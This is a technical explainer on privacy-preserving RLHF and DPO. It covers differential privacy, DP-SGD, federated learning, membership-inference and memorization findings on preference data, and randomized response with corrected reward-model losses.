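# Training reward models on user preferences with differential privacy and federated learning

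## How reward models are trained, and what the two privacy methods promise

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which should be higher for answers people prefer. Developers of AI assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage of training. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they pick, and developers then tune the assistant's language model to produce answers that score well.

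When an assistant's own users supply the comparisons, the training data contains their real questions and preferences, some of which can leak. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, point to attacks that extract training text from a finished model, and to membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data. Two families of methods limit this exposure. Differential privacy bounds how much any one record, or any one person, can change the trained model. Federated learning moves the training onto users' devices, so the raw data never has to reach the developer. Developers can use either method or both.

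### From a choice to a reward

Each item of training data is a preference record, which contains a prompt, two candidate answers, and a label that marks the preferred one. In an invented example, a user writes that she has fallen behind on her rent after six weeks in a psychiatric ward, and asks for help with a letter to her landlord. One answer is a short letter that mentions only "a period of illness". The other is longer, names the hospital and cites tenants' rights. She picks the short one. The record contains her debt and her hospital stay, and her choice strongly suggests that she does not want her landlord to know about the stay.

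To learn from choices like hers, a developer needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. For a prompt x and answers a and b,

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives the short letter 1.2 and the long one 0.2, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that she picks the short letter is 73%. A gap of 3 would make it 95%, and a gap of zero 50%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing on its own. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy that the rewards lead to.

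Training searches for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Writing y_w for the preferred answer in a record and y_l for the rejected one, the developer minimises

loss = − average over records of log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)).

With the scores above, the tenant's record contributes −log 0.73, or about 0.31, to the loss. Had she picked the long letter, the same scores would have given a loss of about 1.31, and the next training step would have pushed the two rewards towards the opposite order. The reward model usually starts as a copy of a fine-tuned language model, with a linear layer added on top to produce the score. The approach assumes that some hidden reward function generates people's choices. Nobody can observe that function, and the Bradley-Terry model is a convenient guess about its form.

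### From the reward to the policy

The language model that writes the answers is the policy, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. Developers keep a frozen copy of it from before preference training, the reference policy π_ref, and look for a new policy π that maximises

average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The average runs over prompts x and the answers y that the new policy generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's distribution of answers has moved from the old one, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on the kind of text that people compared. Rafailov and colleagues explain that without it, the policy can drift into text where the scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

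This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. For the two letters, whose rewards differ by 1, setting β = 1 raises the short letter's probability relative to the long one's by a factor of 2.7. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could write, which makes the formula impractical to calculate directly. Developers therefore approximate the solution by reinforcement learning, commonly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples answers, scores them and adjusts the policy.

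Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. They solve the formula above for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The Z(x) term is identical in both, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss that depends on nothing but the policy and the reference policy:

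loss = − average of log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, with the most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF with PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding single-turn dialogue. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that RLHF uses preference records to train a reward model, while DPO trains the policy on them directly. This matters for privacy because, under DPO, the public can query the same model that was trained on the private records.

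### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a training procedure, and the procedure has to involve chance. The definition compares what the procedure would produce from two data sets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. A procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

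Differential privacy guarantees that anything an outsider observes about the trained model would have been nearly as likely if any one record had been absent from the training data. The number ε limits the ratio between the probabilities with and without that record, and δ is a small allowance beyond that limit. Together they form the privacy budget, and smaller values mean a stronger guarantee.

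Values of ε are hard to compare without two details that the phrase "except for one record" leaves open. The first is the unit the privacy budget applies to, which can be a label, a whole preference record, or everything one person contributed. The second is how the data sets may differ. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) note in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google Research, that at the same ε, a definition that lets one record be swapped for any other is roughly twice as strong as one that only lets a record be added or removed.

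*Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, by the privacy researcher Ted, works out how much an observer can infer when ε = 1. It assumes the strongest attacker Ted can think of, one who knows every record in the data set except the target's. This attacker starts with some suspicion that the target's record is in the data and updates it after seeing the output. Under pure DP (δ = 0), the update can multiply or divide the odds by at most e^ε, which is about 2.72 for ε = 1. An attacker who starts at 50% can end up anywhere between 27% and 73%, and one who starts at 10% can reach at most 23%. The same limits apply to attackers who know less about the other records.

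The limits loosen quickly as ε grows. Ted calculates that at ε = 5, a suspicion of 10% can grow to 94%. Ponomareva and colleagues report that deep learning projects usually settle for an ε of up to 10, where the same 10% could in principle grow to more than 99.9%. They still see advantages in a weak but finite guarantee. But strictly as a bound on inference, ε = 10 rules out very little, so any reassurance at that level has to come from elsewhere, such as tests with actual attacks.

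In the worst case that Ponomareva and colleagues describe, a procedure with budget (ε, δ) could expose each record outright with probability δ. With 100,000 records and δ = 0.00001, that is one exposed record on average. The common advice is therefore to keep δ far below one divided by the number of records. Most private training relies on Gaussian noise, which does not fail this way; its guarantee weakens gradually.

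Differential privacy does not stop people from learning general facts. Any harm that follows from a differentially private analysis could have happened even if the person had not contributed, according to *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023). That document was a draft for the US standards institute NIST, and a final version replaced it in March 2025. If thousands of tenants prefer letters that leave out the diagnosis, the reward model will learn that preference, and an observer may guess, without relying on this tenant's record, that she shares it.

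### Two properties: post-processing and composition

Any further computation on a private output keeps the same (ε, δ), provided it does not go back to the data. This property, called post-processing, holds whether an attacker is analysing the output or a developer is building on it. Cho and Sun's whole method depends on it. They train a private reward model and then use it to pick among answers from the reference policy, with no further privacy loss. The condition is easy to break by accident. In the RLHF objective as Rafailov and colleagues write it, the prompts for tuning the policy come from the preference data set itself. A developer who reuses private prompts in that way is using the data a second time, so the post-processing guarantee no longer applies.

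Privacy loss adds up when the same data is used repeatedly, a property called composition. Suppose a developer trains two reward models on the same records, each with ε = 1 and independent randomness, and releases both. Each release can shift the probability of what an observer sees by a factor of at most e, so the pair can shift it by at most e², which is the guarantee for ε = 2. The attacker who started at 50% can now reach 88%. In general, the ε values add up, and so do the δ values, even when the developer chooses later steps based on earlier outputs. More refined theorems give smaller totals. If the developer splits the records into separate groups and uses each group once, the total is the largest of the individual privacy budgets.

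Composition also applies to hyperparameter tuning. A developer who tries twenty learning rates on the private records and keeps the best model has used the data twenty times. Ponomareva and colleagues list such tuning among the components that need adjusting or accounting for, and they complain that many academic papers do not apply DP rigorously.

### Who holds the raw data

So far, the randomness has been added during training, which assumes that a trusted party holds the raw records. This is the central model of DP. The company that runs the assistant collects the records, trains with noise, and releases a model that satisfies the guarantee. This protects users from outsiders who see the model, but it doesn't protect the stored records, and Near and Darais warn that a breach of the raw data nullifies the guarantee completely.

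In the local model, each person's device randomises their data before sending it, so nobody has to trust the collector. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) defines both the local and central models for preference labels. Its local method, randomized response, reports the true label with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite label otherwise. At ε = 1, the tenant's device would report her real choice 73% of the time. Anything the company later does with the reported labels is post-processing, which can't weaken the guarantee, so a local guarantee implies the central one.

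The local model gives stronger privacy than the central model but adds more error. For a linear reward model, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the extra error from privacy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n under the local model and 1/n under the central one, where n is the number of labels. Quadrupling the labels therefore halves the extra error under the local model and cuts it to a quarter under the central one. For a company with millions of comparisons, this makes the extra error much larger under the local model.

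### Training with noise: DP-SGD

The standard way to train a neural network under central DP is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues put into its usual form in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Ordinary training repeatedly computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to reduce the loss, and takes a small step along it. DP-SGD controls the influence of each record at every step. Abadi and colleagues chose this over adding noise to the finished parameters because nobody has a tight estimate of how much one record can change the final parameters of a deep network, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

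1. Draw a random batch of records and compute the gradient for each record separately. For a reward model, this is the gradient of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) for one preference record. Ordinary training needs only the average over the batch.

2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by multiplying it by min(1, C / its length). With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.6 stays as it is. No record can now move the sum by more than C, however unusual its text.

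3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation s·C to every coordinate, divide by the batch size and take the step. (Most papers write σ for the noise multiplier s.)

4. Keep account of the privacy cost of each step, and at the end state the total (ε, δ) for the whole run.

In the third step, a larger batch reduces the noise in the average gradient. With s = 4 and C = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.04 per coordinate for a batch of 100 records, and 0.004 for a batch of 1,000. This is one reason to use large batches and large data sets in private training. Clipping also introduces error, which more data does not average away. Cho and Sun point out that clipping generally biases the gradient, whereas the added noise is zero on average.

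The accounting in the fourth step determines whether the guarantee is strong enough to be useful. Training takes thousands of steps, and each one uses the data and adds to the total privacy loss. Two facts limit that total. A given record is absent from most batches, so each step reveals less about it than a step using the whole data set would. The exact shape of Gaussian noise also permits a tighter sum than the general composition theorems do. Abadi and colleagues give an example in which each batch contains 1% of the data, s = 4, δ = 0.00001, and training runs for 10,000 steps, so that each record takes part about a hundred times. The best general theorem of the day gave ε ≈ 9.34 for this run, while their own method, the moments accountant, gave ε ≈ 1.26. The noise and the trained model are the same in both cases, but the better proof gives a tighter limit on the attacker who starts at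 50%. Setting δ aside, that attacker can reach at most about 78% under the new bound, compared with near certainty under the old one.

The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has the model's parameters and knows every detail of the training method. The algorithm has changed little in ten years. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) still describes it with the same clipping rule and Gaussian noise.

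### Training without collecting the data

Federated learning trains a model where the data is held. A server sends the current model to a set of clients, which can be phones or whole organisations such as hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends back only the change in the parameters. The server combines these updates into a new model and begins another round. Nobody collects the tenant's letter, but keeping data on the device does not by itself guarantee differential privacy. The update that leaves her phone is computed directly from her records without added noise, and the basic procedure does not limit how far those records can shift the final model or what an attacker could work out from it. Ponomareva and colleagues class restricted access to raw data as data minimisation, which they treat as a different principle from the anonymisation that DP provides. They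 also list individual users' updates and the partly trained models sent to clients among the things an adversary might see. A developer who wants the formal guarantee as well has to limit each contribution and add noise within the federated procedure.

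## What preference records reveal, and whom a guarantee covers

Differential privacy is defined against a worst-case attacker, so a developer may wonder how much a real one could learn. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) measured this for membership inference on preference data, with an attacker who already holds a candidate record. A landlord who vaguely suspects the tenant's hospital stay could do little with this attack, because he would probably have to guess her text quite closely. Someone who had seen the text elsewhere, say on a shared laptop, could use the attack to confirm that she had sent it to the assistant.

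The attack compares two models. For an answer y to the prompt x, it takes the ratio

ρ(y) = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x),

where π is the policy under attack and π_ref is the reference policy or a model close to it. The score for a whole record is ρ(y_w) − ρ(y_l), and a high score counts as evidence that the record was in the training data. DPO training pushes this score up for the records it uses, so they should score higher than records the policy never saw.

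Feng and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the attack scores a random training record higher than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. They tuned models with DPO and with PPO on two data sets. One pairs each Stack Exchange question with two answers and marks the one with more votes as preferred. The other uses text from IMDB film reviews and marks the answer with positive sentiment as preferred. The table shows the AUROC for whole records.

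| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

On Stack Exchange, DPO leaks heavily at every model size, while PPO hardly leaks at all. PPO trains on answers the policy generates itself, so the recorded answers never enter its loss. On IMDB, the DPO leak fades as the models grow. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the task being easy. Within a fifth of a pass through the data, Mistral-7B could tell the preferred answer from the rejected one in over 90% of pairs, which left little to learn from individual records. People's questions to an assistant look more like Stack Exchange than IMDB, so I expect the higher Stack Exchange figures to be the better guide.

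The PPO figures may understate leakage, because a better attack may exist. Older attacks, which score each answer on its own, never exceeded 0.64 on the DPO models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, but the comparison of ratios shows that some of those models leak badly. Feng and colleagues also argue theoretically that DPO overfits the recorded answers more than PPO does, but their argument leaves out the KL penalty, and the measured gap is stronger evidence.

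The attacker also needs the probabilities that both models assign to a text, which is realistic for models with public weights but much less so for a closed service. The attack still works with an imperfectly matched comparison model. When Feng and colleagues attacked OpenLLaMA 7B on Stack Exchange using the 3B model for comparison, or the other way round, the AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.88.

An attacker who knows a record's prompt and both answers can also try to infer the label, which is the answer the person chose. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that checks how strongly the tuned policy separates the two answers, compared with a model that never saw the labels. On the paper's score for this attack, where higher means more leakage, ordinary DPO scored between 7.4 and 9.8 on three data sets. Four methods that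 protect only the label scored at most 1.21 with ε = 1.

### What the finished model repeats

Membership inference requires an attacker who already has the text. It would be more alarming if a model reproduced its training records for people who had never seen them. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested for this at each stage of RLHF, mainly in Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters. They generated 6,554 Python examples, some with invented file paths, many of which contained a person's name. They then gave the trained model the start of an example. They counted the example as memorised if the continuation almost matched the original, with an edit distance of at most a tenth of the text's length, and a control model that had never seen the examples failed to produce it.

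After direct fine-tuning on the examples, the model had memorised 17.6% of the ordinary code and 50% of the planted file paths. When the examples were used to train the reward model instead, and the policy learned from its scores, those shares were 0.9% and zero. Pappu and colleagues also tested identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that also trains the policy directly on preference data. Two Gemma models trained with IPO memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the ordinary code, but only 0.6% of the file paths. The results agree with Feng and colleagues' finding that a separate reward model passes on much less of the recorded text.

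That benefit is easy to lose in an earlier training stage. Of 319 examples that the model had memorised during fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% remained memorised after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model repeated the file paths in 54.8% of completions. Reinforcement learning left that rate unchanged under a strong KL penalty and reduced it to 12.6% under the weakest one. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, so it also preserves what the reference policy has memorised. This matters in practice because, as Jiang and colleagues note, developers often warm up a model by fine-tuning it on text from the preference data before they run DPO.

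Pappu and colleagues conclude that a company could put sensitive user data into a reward model at low risk, but their test only catches near-copies. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, show how much such a test can miss. They prompted OLMo 2, a model with published training data, with little more than the marker that opens a user's turn, then searched the fine-tuning data for the closest match to each output. They found at least ten times as much training data when they compared texts by meaning instead of by characters. One output repeated a maths question with different multiple-choice options, and scored 0.70 on character similarity and 0.99 on similarity of meaning. A paraphrase of the tenant's letter would reveal her hospital stay just as surely as an exact copy.

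Multiplying the 0.9% by ten would be wrong, though, because Barbero and colleagues studied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, not preference pairs, and set the threshold for a match by hand.

All these attacks query the policy, so they don't show how much the reward model itself leaks. Pappu and colleagues found that reward models trained on the file-path examples scored the positive ones high and the negative ones low, while a reward model that had not seen them scored both groups about the same. This hints at leakage, but every positive example contained one of the same hundred paths, so the models may have learned the pattern and not the individual records. Still, low leakage from a PPO policy is no evidence that a developer can safely publish the reward model or send it to thousands of phones for federated training.

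### Who is in a record

Preference records can reveal information about the person who judges the answers. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of investment advisers who rate recommendations written by a language model. Their choices can expose their strategies, appetite for risk and financial goals. Jiang and colleagues add that choices between answers to political or ethical questions can reveal someone's beliefs or group membership.

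The person who writes the prompt may reveal far more than the person who picks the answer, who may be someone else. The tenant did both, so her record exposes her through both her question and her choice. When a company pays contractors to compare answers to its customers' questions, the label concerns the contractor, while the text concerns the customer.

The text can also concern people who took no part, such as the tenant's landlord. Guarantees defined by contributions are hard to apply to them. Suppose twenty tenants of the same building ask for help with letters to their landlord. Removing one record, or everything one tenant wrote, still leaves the other nineteen tenants' letters in the data. With ε = 1 for each tenant and δ = 0, the guarantee for all twenty together is ε = 20, which is too weak to limit in practice what the model could reveal about the landlord.

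### Three units of protection

The table shows whom a guarantee covers when its unit is a label, a record or a user. The definition of differential privacy compares two data sets, called neighbours.

| Unit | What may change between neighbouring data sets | Who is covered | Who is not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The label of one record; the prompt and both answers stay the same | The person who judged, for that one choice | The person who asked, and anyone named in the text |
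| Record | One whole record: prompt, both answers and label | Everyone the record concerns, as far as that record goes | Anyone who appears in many records, whose protection weakens with each one |
| User | Everything one person contributed | That contributor, across all their records | Third parties whom several contributors mention |

Label privacy places no limit on what a model reveals about the text. A model that reproduced the tenant's question word for word would still satisfy label privacy at any ε, as long as her choice between the two letters stayed hidden. Label privacy also does not limit an attacker's ability to find out whether the developer trained on her question, because both neighbouring data sets contain it.

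Record-level privacy protects both the text and the label, but only for one record at a time. If the tenant asks for five versions of her letter and compares two answers each time, she contributes five records about the same hospital stay. A guarantee of ε = 1 per record then gives her a weaker guarantee of ε = 5 overall. Zhang and colleagues argue for user-level privacy because people who use an assistant typically contribute many records.

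User-level privacy depends on how the developer assigns records to people. If contractors judge customers' questions and the developer groups the records by contractor, the records of a customer whose questions went to ten contractors are spread across ten "users", so the guarantee for her is correspondingly weaker.

A guarantee called "user-level" may not cover everything a user contributes. Zhang and colleagues define full user-level privacy, but their proposed method provides user-level label privacy, which hides all of one person's labels and treats the text as public. Its ε and the ε of a record-level method bound different things, so comparing the two numbers does not show which guarantee is stronger.

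### Are the prompts public?

Whether label privacy is enough depends on where the prompts came from. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that prompts are not sensitive because developers typically sample them from an existing data set that is public knowledge. They give the example of InstructGPT, for which OpenAI drew prompts from a pre-collected data set, had the model write answers and asked human labellers to choose among them. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption, citing Chowdhury and colleagues.

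Jiang and colleagues give a clearer example, a summarisation data set in which the prompts are public Reddit posts, a language model wrote the summaries, and annotators picked the better one. Only the annotator's judgement is private in such a record. Full record-level protection would add noise to hide text anyone can read, making the model worse with no gain in privacy.

Cho and Sun reply that label privacy protects the annotator, but the person at risk in the settings they study is the end user. Their example is a question from a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who was diagnosed with early-onset Parkinson's disease two years ago. The neurologist has suggested switching from Azilect to another type of drug, and the patient is worried about impulse control problems. The question contains no name, but the age, job, region and diagnosis together could identify someone. One of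 the candidate answers repeats the diagnosis and approximate age, so hiding only the prompt would not help. Cho and Sun therefore want the guarantee to cover the whole record.

The two sides differ mainly in which kind of data collection they have in mind, and Jiang and colleagues concede the main point, that protecting only the preference is insufficient when prompts or answers are themselves sensitive. But the case for label privacy sometimes goes further than its premise supports. Pre-collected data may still be private, since a company can store its customers' questions for years without publishing them. Zhang and colleagues also motivate their work with the worry that language models infer personal traits from people's queries, which a guarantee for labels does not prevent. Jiang and colleagues name healthcare, finance and legal assistance as areas where preference data is especially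 risky, but users' questions in those areas are about as private as their choices.

The assumption that prompts are public holds when paid annotators compare answers to published questions or public posts. It also holds for prompts written by a language model, if the model did not draw on private text. Deleted posts are a small exception, because a model trained on a post may still be able to repeat it after its author has taken it down.

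Protecting only the labels is not enough when an assistant asks its own users to choose between two answers, or when contractors choose but the prompts come from customers. In both cases, developers need at least record-level privacy, and they need user-level privacy if the same people return repeatedly.

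## Hiding the label: randomized response and corrected losses

When the prompts and answers are public, only the person's choice of answer needs protection. Randomized response, which dates from 1965, protects that choice by having the device keep the true label with probability p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and flip it with probability q = 1 − p. At ε = 0.1, it flips 47.5% of the labels, so a reported label is barely better than a guess. The guarantee has δ = 0, because any report is at most p/q = e^ε times as likely under one true choice as under the other. This guarantee covers a single label and weakens with each additional label the same person gives.

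The developer can't tell which reported labels are false but knows how many to expect, and can use that number to correct the training loss.

### How flipped labels bias the loss

Write z for the reward gap in favour of the answer the person really preferred. With the true label, the loss on the record is −log σ(z). With a flipped label it is −log σ(−z), which equals −log σ(z) + z. Averaged over the coin, the loss is therefore

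p · [−log σ(z)] + q · [−log σ(z) + z] = −log σ(z) + q·z.

The first term on the right is the loss on the true label. The second is a bias that grows with the reward gap, so training on flipped labels keeps the rewards of good and bad answers too close together. Collecting more records does not reduce this bias, because each new record adds the same amount on average.

If 90% of people prefer the first of two answers, the reward gap between them is 2.2. At ε = 1, only 68% of the reports favour the first answer, and a reward model trained on those reports learns a gap of 0.78. The learned gap for a pair can never exceed ε. Even if everybody preferred the first answer, a share q of the reports would favour the second, so the learned gap would be log(p/q) = ε. Small gaps shrink proportionally less than large ones (a gap of 1 becomes 0.43), so multiplying all the rewards by a constant would not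 restore the original gaps.

In this example, the better answer still gets the higher reward. Reward accuracy measures only whether two answers are in the right order, so it can be high even when the gaps between their rewards are badly wrong. But the tuned policy depends on the size of those gaps. Its formula contains r(x,y)/β, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β, and the policy stays closer to the reference policy than the developer intended.

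### Deriving the correction

The repair is a new loss ℓ̃, calculated from the reported label, whose average over the coin equals the ordinary loss ℓ on the true label. If the two answers are a and b, ℓ̃ has to satisfy

p·ℓ̃(a) + q·ℓ̃(b) = ℓ(a) for a person who prefers a, and

q·ℓ̃(a) + p·ℓ̃(b) = ℓ(b) for a person who prefers b.

These are two linear equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

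ℓ̃(a) = [p·ℓ(a) − q·ℓ(b)] / (p − q),

with a and b swapped for the other label. If g is the reward gap in favour of the reported answer, this simplifies to

ℓ̃ = −log σ(g) − g / (e^ε − 1).

The tenant from the earlier example prefers the short letter, and the reward model scores it 1 point higher than the other, so the ordinary loss is 0.31. At ε = 1, her device reports the true label with probability 73%, which gives a corrected loss of −0.27, and flips it with probability 27%, which gives 1.90. The expected corrected loss is therefore 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss. Without the correction, the expected loss would be 0.58.

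Chowdhury and colleagues designed this loss, up to a constant factor, for private reward models. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) later described it more simply. The correction replaces the reported label, coded as 1 or 0, with (label − q) / (p − q) and leaves the rest of the ordinary loss unchanged. At ε = 1, the two labels become 1.58 and −0.58. The correction also works for DPO, with the difference in log-ratios in place of the reward gap.

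The corrected loss is unbiased, but it adds noise to training. In ordinary training, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is never steeper than 1. The correction adds 1/(e^ε − 1) to that steepness, which is 0.58 at ε = 1 and 9.5 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.1, every record pushes the model hard towards the reported answer, but the report is right only 52.5% of the time, so the useful signal appears only when a great many of these pushes cancel.

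The corrected loss on a single record also has no lower limit, since it keeps falling as the gap grows. A large network trained many times on the same records could lower its training loss indefinitely by memorising the reports, including the false ones. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in theory by limiting the size of the parameters.

An alternative keeps the original loss and accounts for the coin flip in the predicted probability of each report. The probability that the device reports a is p·σ(z) + q·σ(−z), where z is now the reward gap in favour of a, and the developer can fit the rewards that make the reports most probable. Chowdhury and colleagues considered this method, but their error bound for it holds only when ε is larger than the biggest reward gap the model can express. Otherwise, the objective loses the convexity that their proof relies on. Wu, Thareja and colleagues use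 the same method in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) and prove a bound for every ε above zero, though it assumes that training finds the best possible fit.

### How many more labels it takes

The sharpest results concern a linear reward, where the reward is a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and answer. A developer gets such a model by freezing a language model and training only the final layer. Without privacy, the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) for n labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that local label privacy adds an error of order

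(1 / (e^ε − 1)) · √(d/n),

and that no local method can improve on this order. With the corrected loss, the error bound as a whole grows by a factor of (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1). Error falls with the square root of n, so the number of labels needed for the same accuracy grows by the square of that factor.

| ε | Share of labels flipped | Growth in error | Labels needed for equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
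| 2 | 12% | 1.3 times | 1.7 times as many |
| 1 | 27% | 2.2 times | 4.7 times as many |
| 0.5 | 38% | 4.1 times | 17 times as many |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 20 times | 400 times as many |

The last column fits pairs on which people are evenly split, but it understates how many labels clear-cut pairs need. If 90% of people prefer one answer, estimating that share at ε = 1 takes about 11 times as many labels as estimating it equally well from true labels. This is because true labels for such a pair vary little, while the coin adds as much randomness as it does for any other pair.

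Comparing more than two answers also increases the error. Chowdhury and colleagues extend the method to a person who picks the best of K answers. The device reports the true pick with probability e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise names one of the other answers at random. With four answers and ε = 1, fewer than half the reports are true, and the error grows by a factor of 3.3, compared with 2.2 for two answers.

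Under the central model, the extra error is of order poly(d)/(εn), where poly(d) is some power of the number of features and n is the number of labels. The method that Chowdhury and colleagues analyse adds one random linear term to the total loss before minimising it. This noise must be large enough to hide the largest effect any one label can have, which does not depend on n. The total loss grows with n while the noise stays the same size, so the effect of the noise falls as 1/n. Under local privacy, noise is added to each label separately. The n errors partly cancel, but their sum still grows like √n, so the average error is of order 1/√n.

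Ignoring constants and the number of features, the extra error for a million labels at ε = 1 is nearly 600 times larger in the local model than in the central model. The proof for the central model covers only the exact minimum of the noisy loss, which practical training never quite reaches. Chowdhury and colleagues note that adding noise again, this time to the result, can fix this without changing the order of the error.

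### Tests on language models

The best evidence on whether the correction works outside linear models comes from PrivDPO, which Jiang and colleagues present as an alternative to randomized response. PrivDPO leaves the label as it is and multiplies each record's DPO loss by a random weight, which is sometimes negative. The weights are chosen so that the gradient is right on average. A little algebra shows that, for a single pass through the data, this is equivalent to randomized response with the corrected loss, since both produce the same two possible gradients with the same probabilities. They differ over several passes, because PrivDPO draws new weights each time and incurs a further privacy loss of ε, while a device that has randomized its label once can reuse the result with no further privacy loss.

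The baseline that Jiang and colleagues call randomized response uses the flipped labels without correction, so their experiments measure how much the correction helps. They trained three models on Anthropic's HH data, which contains 161,000 pairs of assistant answers labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives reward accuracy, calculated from the rewards implied by the DPO policy.

| Model | Uncorrected, ε = 0.5 | Corrected, ε = 0.5 | Uncorrected, ε = 1 | Corrected, ε = 1 | Non-private DPO |
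|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 59.0% | 61.1% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

The correction raises accuracy by one to three points. Some of these gains are close to the variation between training runs, which was about a point, and each figure comes from a single run. The correction changed the reward gaps far more. At ε = 1, the average gap was 0.06 to 0.14 without the correction, 0.16 to 0.36 with it, and 0.31 to 0.49 without privacy. As the bias term predicts, label noise shrinks the gaps much more than it changes the order of the answers.

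The correction helped larger models more. At ε = 0.5, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 by less than a point at 3 billion parameters, 6.5 points at 14 billion and almost 10 at 32 billion, where the uncorrected model reached only 55.5%. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the three smaller corrected models won 58% to 70% of comparisons with their uncorrected counterparts at the same ε, and 40% to 49% of comparisons with non-private DPO.

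Jiang and colleagues also point out that the usual warm-up before DPO leaks labels, because it fine-tunes the model only on the preferred answers. PrivDPO instead fine-tunes on both answers equally, which reveals nothing about which one was preferred. The non-private baseline kept the usual warm-up, and this difference may explain a small part of its lead.

### Private labels with a separate reward model

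Wu and colleagues tested randomized response in the older pipeline, which trains a reward model and then runs PPO. Their method, PPKL-RLHF, fits the reward model to the randomized labels by including the probability of a flip in the model's predictions. In theory, it then lowers the reward where the data leave it uncertain, so that training does not push the policy toward responses with overestimated rewards. They started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and used 38,821 training pairs from the helpfulness part of the HH data.

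| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 0.538 |
| PPKL-RLHF, ε = 0.1 | 0.530 |
| PPKL-RLHF, ε = 0.5 | 0.554 |
| PPKL-RLHF, ε = 2 | 0.607 |
| DPO without privacy | 0.704 |

Wu and colleagues do not name the opponent in these comparisons. The most likely candidates are the recorded answers in the test set. It is probably not the starting model, which would score about 0.5 against itself. This uncertainty makes the win rates hard to compare with those in other papers.

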